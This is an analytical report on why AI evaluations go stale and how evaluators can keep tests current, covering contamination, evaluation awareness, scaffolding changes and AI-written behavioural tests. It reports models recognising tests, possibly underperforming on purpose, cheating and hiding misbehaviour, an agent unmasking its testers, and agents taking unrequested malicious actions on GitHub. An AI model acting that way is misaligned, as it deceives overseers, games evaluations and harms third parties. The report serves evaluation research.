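- Marker strings are unusual sequences of characters that authors put in every test file. Developers can filter out any document containing the string, and an evaluator can check whether a model is able to reproduce it. This fails if a developer doesn't filter, or if someone copies the questions without the string.
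- No-logging agreements require whoever runs the model to delete the questions afterwards. METR insists on this for its private tasks, even when it tests open models through a hosting company. The evaluator usually has to take the company's word for it.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy also can't stop models from getting better at the tasks. In about a year, models went from solving none of the UK institute's private hacking tests to solving most of them, more likely because the models had improved than because the tests had leaked.

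Epoch's held-back problems allow a direct check for contamination. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should do better on them than on the held-back ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the visible Tier 4 problems and 55 percent of the held-back ones, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the visible problems and 42 percent of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. With 28 problems in one group and 20 in the other, a 30-point difference can occur by chance, so a check this small would also miss a lot of contamination.

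### SWE-bench Verified and a rebuilt hacking test

SWE-bench Verified, used in several of the tests above, is a set of real programming problems from public code repositories. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI reassessed it and found two faults. Many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. Scores also increasingly reflected how much of those repositories a model had seen in training, rather than its general programming ability.

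The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so they can partly hide each other. A stalled score on such a test may reflect the checks more than the models. An evaluator can find the first fault by reading failed attempts, but needs new problems to measure the second.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Descriptions of those vulnerabilities, and sometimes working attacks, may be public, so contamination is a plausible reason for the drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. Comparing how long experts take on each version would help to separate the two explanations.

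Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Evaluators shouldn't assume this, because models that have mastered the tasks would score just as high. In a hacking test, training on the test makes a model seem more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards. The problem is worse in a test of behaviour, where a model that has learned the expected answers can look safer than it is.

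### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a test stale from its first use, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even when the test is new. This matters most for tests of tendencies, such as deception or sabotage, where evaluators want to know how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. It can also affect capability tests if the model performs badly on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to have done this.

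Published rates of voiced awareness range from 2.3 percent of the UK institute's interactions with Claude Opus 4.6 to about half of Apollo Research's samples from GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how the two models compare in awareness. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment but gave no rate.

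The rate at which models remark on being tested is also best treated as a minimum for how often they recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without saying so. When the institute asked it directly, Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at telling simulations from real use.

A small calculation shows why the true rate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of all test runs and recognises the test in a share a of them. In the worst case, all the misbehaviour happened in the runs that the model took to be real, and its rate of misbehaviour in those runs was

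b / (1 − a)

If the model misbehaved in 1 percent of all runs and recognised 2.3 percent of all runs as tests, its worst-case rate of misbehaviour in real use is still about 1 percent. That rate rises to 2 percent if it recognised half the runs, and to 20 percent if it recognised 95 percent. If it recognised every run, a good result sets no limit on how it would behave in real use. The calculation assumes that the unrecognised runs resemble real use, which they may not.

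Misbehaviour in a test is still a warning if the model knew that evaluators were watching, just as one kind of result keeps its value after a test saturates. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case, and it is the result a developer needs before a launch.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and OpenAI found and reported the incidents. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something more serious. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. The possibility of hidden misbehaviour is a fair reason to distrust a clean record, but it leaves the developer with hardly any test result that would count as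 good news. The developer therefore has to rely more on evidence from training and from monitoring everyday use.

AI models can recognise test environments in ways the builders don't expect. In April 2026, the UK institute described putting an open-source AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and taking some precautions to hide the agent's location. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Before testing a new model in an environment prepared months ahead, an evaluator can run the same kind of exercise with an available model to check whether the environment is recognisable.

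### Software that no longer fits

The software that connects tasks to a model can go out of date even when the tasks are still good. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it also moved from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK institute. It had earlier estimates for 33 models but made new ones for only 14. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the way they used tools. METR also left out models that had been far behind the best when they were released.

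Changing the software affected some scores. METR ran the old tasks on five models in both systems, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in the new system. On the enlarged task set, three models scored almost the same in both. The software change had a small effect compared with the change of tasks, but METR knew this only because it had run both systems.

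An outdated interface can also hide saturation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that preserves its internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 percent, and the run was cheaper ($19,000 instead of $26,000). An evaluator who used only the standard software would have concluded that the test had more than a third of its range left.

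This makes a low score on an old test hard to interpret. An evaluator needs to run the test at least once with the kind of interface the developer recommends for the new model before using the score to reassure anyone.

### Questions that events have answered

Some tests remain hard, clean and compatible with new models but measure something that no longer matters much. For example, the expert baseline is 38 percent on the UK institute's private biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions. AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed the experts in biology. Officials once learned something from the comparison with experts. Now they expect the next model to beat the baseline, and they need to know whether the model's help would make a difference in a real laboratory.

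The same has happened to tests of research automation. Testing whether a model could speed up AI research was useful while the answer was uncertain, but by November 2026 METR was studying how much AI had already sped up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes the study's finding as a possible doubling of the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to rely heavily on non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Studying the actual speedup gets closer to the real risk than scoring a model on a set of tasks, but outsiders can't check the result.

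Hacking tests used to focus on whether a model could carry out an attack when told to. In the incident that the UK's AISI disclosed in August 2026, agents took unrequested malicious actions on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. AISI had allowed internet access and had the developers' hacking filters switched off to measure the most the models could do, which was common practice among evaluators. The incident made that setup hard to defend and showed that testing ability alone misses part of the danger. On 28 September, AISI published results from a new evaluation of unsanctioned attacks, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had.

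Evaluators can't estimate when a test will go stale for this reason, as they can when its scores are rising. But they can at least read incident reports and check whether any of their tests would have caught the reported behaviour.

### Useful lives by type of test

Hard questions and short, self-contained hacking tasks have stayed useful as tests for about a year. Long tasks for AI agents have stayed useful for only a few months, although evaluators built them to be harder. One reason may be that agents had become good at long tasks in general before evaluators finished the tests. Another may be that long tasks are expensive, so a test has few of them, and a model needs to master only a handful to reach the top score.

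Tests of behaviour have no typical lifespan, because each new model may or may not recognise them. Tests built from public code or known software flaws are the most exposed to contamination, but it is hard to tell when they go stale, because scores keep rising whether or not the model was trained on the answers.

Open-ended tasks that people judge may last longest. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and their update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. That leaves models a lot of room to improve, but the tasks are only weeks old, so it is too early to know how long they will last. People also have to mark them, which takes time after the model arrives.

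Most of these figures come from tests whose results are public, and evaluators' private tests may age differently. Fewer developers can train on a private test, which should slow contamination, but its errors may last longer because fewer people check it. Evaluators also have more reason to announce that a model has beaten a test than that nothing has changed, so tests that go stale quickly are more visible than tests that last. Much of the public record comes from METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit. Those measurements shared tasks and methods, so they can't confirm one another as independent tests would.

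For tests scored by task length, an evaluator can make a rough forecast. If the best model's time horizon is h when the test is finished, the test measures reliably up to T, and time horizons double every d days, the test will last about

d × log₂(T / h)

When METR began using its enlarged set, h was 5.3 hours. The set is reliable up to 16 hours, so h could double about 1.6 times before reaching that limit. METR estimated that h had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the set should have lasted about seven months. At the faster rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it should have lasted between four and five months. METR issued its warning after just over three months.

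A forecast can easily be too optimistic because of the doubling time it assumes. In November 2025, the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat the revised trend too. A hacking test with the same threefold room to grow would have lasted almost 13 months by the first estimate and about seven by the second.

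To last a full year from January 2026, METR's set would have needed to measure reliably up to about 37 hours at the slower of its two rates, or 93 hours at the faster. A skilled person would need about one working week to complete a single 37-hour task and more than two for a 93-hour task.

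## Keeping a current set of tests ready between releases

If evaluators wait until a test goes stale to start building its replacement, they have no current test to run until they finish the new one. To avoid this gap, they have to keep building tests between releases, usually before anyone has announced the next model.

### How many replacements to build at once

If a test takes B months to build and stays useful for L months, an evaluator has to finish a replacement every L months, so on average B/L replacements are in production at any time for each risk area. The preparation in the earlier illustrative assessment took 105 working days, or about five months. With B = 5 and a useful life of 14 months, like that of FrontierMath Tier 4, B/L is 0.36. One team would spend just over a third of its time on the area and could also cover a second one.

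If a test stays useful for four months, close to the useful life of METR's enlarged task set, B/L rises to 1.25 and one team can't keep up. Even working without a break, it would finish a test only every five months, leaving the evaluator without a current test for one month in five. To close the gap, a second team would have to start each replacement a month before the first team finished the test being replaced, without seeing how any model does on that test. Across four risk areas, the evaluator would need five teams instead of about one and a half.

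Some months also require more new tests than average. GPT-6 Astra alone came close to the top score on tests of mathematics, software exploits and unfamiliar games. An evaluator with just enough staff for an average month would fall behind in several areas at once. Keeping finished tests in reserve helps, but unused tests become less useful as models improve.

### Aiming at models that don't exist yet

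A test has to be hard enough for the models that exist at the end of its useful life, B + L months after work on it begins. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every d months, the test needs tasks that are

2^((B + L)/d)

times as long as those the best models manage when building starts. "Manage" here means succeeding half the time. With d = 4, B = 5 and L = 12, the answer is 2^4.25, or about 19 times.

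The result depends heavily on the doubling time, d. METR's January 2026 analysis gives three different doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes. The last column assumes that the best models can manage 16-hour tasks when building starts. Sixteen hours is the upper limit of what METR's task set could measure reliably, so it may be too low for the best models of late 2026.

| Start of METR's trend | Doubling time | Required multiple | Required task length |
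|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 6 | 100 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 56 | 900 hours |

A single attempt at a 900-hour task would take one person more than 22 working weeks, about as long as the five months allowed for building the whole test. Harder tests therefore take longer to build, so builders have to aim even further ahead.

The doubling time is uncertain even for a fixed period. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's earlier data, estimates it at about 4.3 months, with a 95 percent credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The required multiple falls from 24 to 10 across that interval.

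The starting point is also uncertain. METR says its confidence intervals for time horizons often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because it has only about 230 tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With d = 4, a 10 percent change in the doubling time changes the multiple from 19 to either 15 or 26, so an error in the starting point could matter more than an error in the doubling time.

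The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The assumption looks reasonable for long tasks, but none of METR's tasks took over 30 hours at the time, and the table calls for tasks of 100 hours or more.

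Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks that software can check still looked exponential in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish. Evaluators have no reliable d to put into the formula for those tasks.

It therefore makes more sense for the tests to cover a range of difficulties than to aim for a single one. Building them faster also helps: with a doubling time of four months (d = 4), finishing four months sooner halves the required task length.

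### Making a test last longer

In a test set with graded difficulty, each longer task keeps the set useful for longer. A set with tasks of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours covers four doublings, or 16 months at d = 4. However, one human attempt at the 256-hour task takes more time than attempting each of the other four once. Evaluators would therefore spend most of their human baseline budget on tasks that current models fail.

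Partial credit makes those failures more useful. On the UK institute's 32-step network attack, models differed in how many steps they completed even before any of them could finish.

Another option is a task without a known top score. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 computer science problems for which nobody knows the best solution, but a program can check and score each answer. In one, the model writes code to pack block shapes into the smallest grid it can, and the score is the share of the grid that the shapes fill. A human expert scored 87 percent and GPT-5 scored 47 percent. Evaluators can generate new versions by changing the number of shapes, so memorised answers are of little use.

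Scores on tests like this can still reach a ceiling. A packing can't fill more than 100 percent of the grid, so even a perfect one would beat the expert by only 13 points. Mang and colleagues found the best models far behind human experts in December 2025, but that was a year ago. There is also no obvious score at which a model becomes dangerous. For hacking, evaluators could instead measure how much computing a model needs to take over a simulated network. That amount keeps falling even after models succeed every time, and more attackers can afford an attack that needs less computing.

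Evaluators can also keep a private reserve of tasks to use if they suspect the others have leaked. The reserve can saturate too, so they should periodically check that it is still hard enough.

A retirement rule states in advance when a test stops counting as evidence and for which decisions. METR's 16-hour warning works like a partial retirement, since METR can still use the tasks for weaker models. But METR gave the warning only when it reported the result for an early version of Mythos Preview. With a rule written earlier, readers would have known what to expect, and it would have been harder for anyone to drop a test just because a model did too well on it.

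The rule should also say when to start the replacement. If a test measures reliably up to T, work has to begin when the best model's time horizon reaches

T / 2^(B/d)

For METR's limit of 16 hours, with B = 5 and d = 4, work on a successor set needs to start when models reach 6.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was already at 5.3 hours when METR released the current set, so at this rate that work needed to start about six weeks after the release.

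### Building with shared software

Much of the work of building a new test is unrelated to what it tests. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* says that teams often rewrite extensive setup code each time they design a hacking benchmark. To reduce this work, AISI offers Inspect, the open-source system that METR adopted in January 2026. A companion collection provides more than 200 ready-made tests. Because these are based on open benchmarks, they are more useful for checking software and comparing models than as secret tests.

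In June 2026, AISI also released an *Engineering Playbook*, which describes how the rest of its system isolates agents, manages and audits connections to developers' models, gives researchers a place to work, and runs very large open models. Teams can adopt one part without the others.

AISI provides users' accounts of the time Inspect saves, but no measurements. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure environments for agents. METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect.

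If shared software halved the time needed to build the test environments in the illustrative assessment, preparation would fall from 105 working days to 75, or about 3.6 months. With a useful life of four months, the ratio of preparation time to useful life (B/L) would fall from 1.25 to 0.9, so one team could just keep up. Shared software would do little to reduce the time experts need to write questions or attempt the tasks.

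If most evaluators use the same software, a fault in it can distort all their results in the same way. Models may also learn to recognise its typical file names and instructions. Evaluators can reduce both risks by occasionally running the same tasks in a different system.

### Tests written and run by models

Developers also have to keep renewing their tests. To produce tests faster, Anthropic has released Petri and Bloom, two tools in which AI models do much of the work.

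In Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation and an AI agent plays the users and tools in a long conversation with the model being tested. Anthropic said researchers could use it to test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour in minutes. The UK institute used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests look more realistic to the model. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder created Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover at least means Anthropic no longer controls a tool it uses to assess its own models.

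Researchers use Petri to explore a model's behaviour and Bloom to measure how often a known behaviour occurs. With Bloom, the researcher defines the behaviour, and one or more models interpret the definition, invent scenarios, act them out with the model under test and score the transcripts. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built four sets of tests this way, including one for sabotage and one for resisting shutdown, and ran them on 16 models. Designing, refining and generating the tests took a few days, so evaluators could write new scenarios for every release.

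Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom in two ways:

- They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, one at a time, and compared each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often.
- They scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had one of 0.75.

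Both results are encouraging but limited. A model following an instruction to behave oddly is probably easier to catch than one that hides a tendency it picked up in training. The correlation of 0.86 is based on only 40 transcripts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined their scoring instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

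Bloom doesn't suit tests that depend on whether code works or a task is complete, because the scoring model may not be able to verify this. It therefore saves little time on hacking tests, which are among the slowest to build. It also simulates tools instead of using real ones, and newer Claude models often noticed that they were being tested.

A model may also share blind spots with the model it tests, especially if the same company trained both. If neither treats a subtle manipulation as wrong, the testing model won't write a scenario for it or mark it down when scoring. In Bloom's published tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did all the writing, acting and scoring, and several of the models tested were also Claude models.

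Bloom's results support part of this objection. When different models acted out the same scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one of the odd behaviours, increasing cheerfulness. The instructed and uninstructed models differed by about 1 point on a 10-point scale, compared with about 6 when other models did the acting. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone could have missed the behaviour. This shows that a test-writing model can have a blind spot, but not that the tested model shares it.

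The self-promotion result is some evidence against the objection, because Opus 4.1 found the behaviour in another Claude model that nobody had instructed to show it. But the researchers had told Bloom to look for self-promotion. The objection is strongest for behaviours that nobody has named, where the test writer has to decide what to look for.

Models still seem poor at deciding what to test, since METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For now, people should probably choose what to test and let models write the variations. Using models from two developers as writers and judges, and reading the cases where they disagree, would catch some blind spots. Human-written scenarios could catch some of the blind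 spots both models share.

### Advance notice from developers

Even with a set of tests ready, evaluators still have to run them on the new model, and they lose time if they learn about its features only when they get access. Once METR has connected a model and adjusted the scaffold, the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole process, including checks for cheating, takes at least one to two weeks.

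Developers could shorten this by telling evaluators four things in advance. The times below are rough and assume a new test takes five months to build.

| Information | What evaluators can do with it | How early it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date of access | Book experts and reserve computing power | Two months |
| Tools the model will have | Choose and adapt test environments | Two months |
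| Interface and limits on requests | Repair software and rehearse the connection | Two to four weeks |
| Rough capability | Choose the level of difficulty, or start a harder test | Two weeks to choose, five months to build |

Some of this information is easy to share. For the review of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided METR with a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. A guide like that describes software and reveals little about the model, so a developer could send it well before giving evaluators access. Release dates often change, so a regularly updated range would be more useful to evaluators than a single date.

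A rough estimate of the model's capability is harder to provide, because it is commercially sensitive and the developer may not know it yet. During training, the estimate could come from the checkpoint tests that Apollo Research proposes or from the simple benchmarks that some developers already track. A developer that didn't want to share scores could report only a band, such as "about as capable as our current model", "up to one doubling in task length ahead" or "further ahead". Evaluators embedded in the company, as envisaged in the September 2026 commitment, could see the schedule and the scores directly.

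Evaluators will rarely get five months' notice of a jump in capability. With a few weeks' notice, they can choose among their existing tests, but they can't build a harder one. They should avoid giving developers the tasks in return for notice, since a developer that knows the tasks can train for them.

### Who pays between releases

Renewing the tests also raises costs. The human baselines for METR's original study cost over $150,000. Replacing them every 14 months would cost about $130,000 a year, and replacing them every four months would cost $450,000 a year, even if the new tasks were no longer than the old ones. This work needs funding even when there is no new model to test.

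Government institutes can use their regular budgets to keep tests current. The UK institute developed Inspect, commissioned its simulated networks, and in November 2024 launched a bounty for new tests and scaffolds from outsiders. It doesn't depend on developers for money, so it won't lose a client over a harsh finding, but it still depends on them for access to their models. A new government can also change an institute's budget or priorities.

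Developers' contracts usually cover a particular model, so they are better suited to funding test runs than the months spent building the tests. OpenAI's payments to testers don't depend on the result, which removes the most direct pressure, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason not to upset its client. A retainer would pay for work between releases, but it would also make the evaluator's permanent staff dependent on the developer. Several developers could share the cost through a fund that none of them controls, which would make the evaluator less dependent on any one company.

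Donations can fund slow work without involving developers, although donors may lose interest or own shares in AI companies. METR, which accepts donations, assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement that gave it ten business days of access (METR, 2026). That is longer than any of the 2026 windows listed earlier, but half of the EU Code's 20 days.

METR refused payment, but Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests. METR approved the final text.

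The heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had a partial remedy, which was METR's right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Governments and donors could make the same right a condition of their funding.
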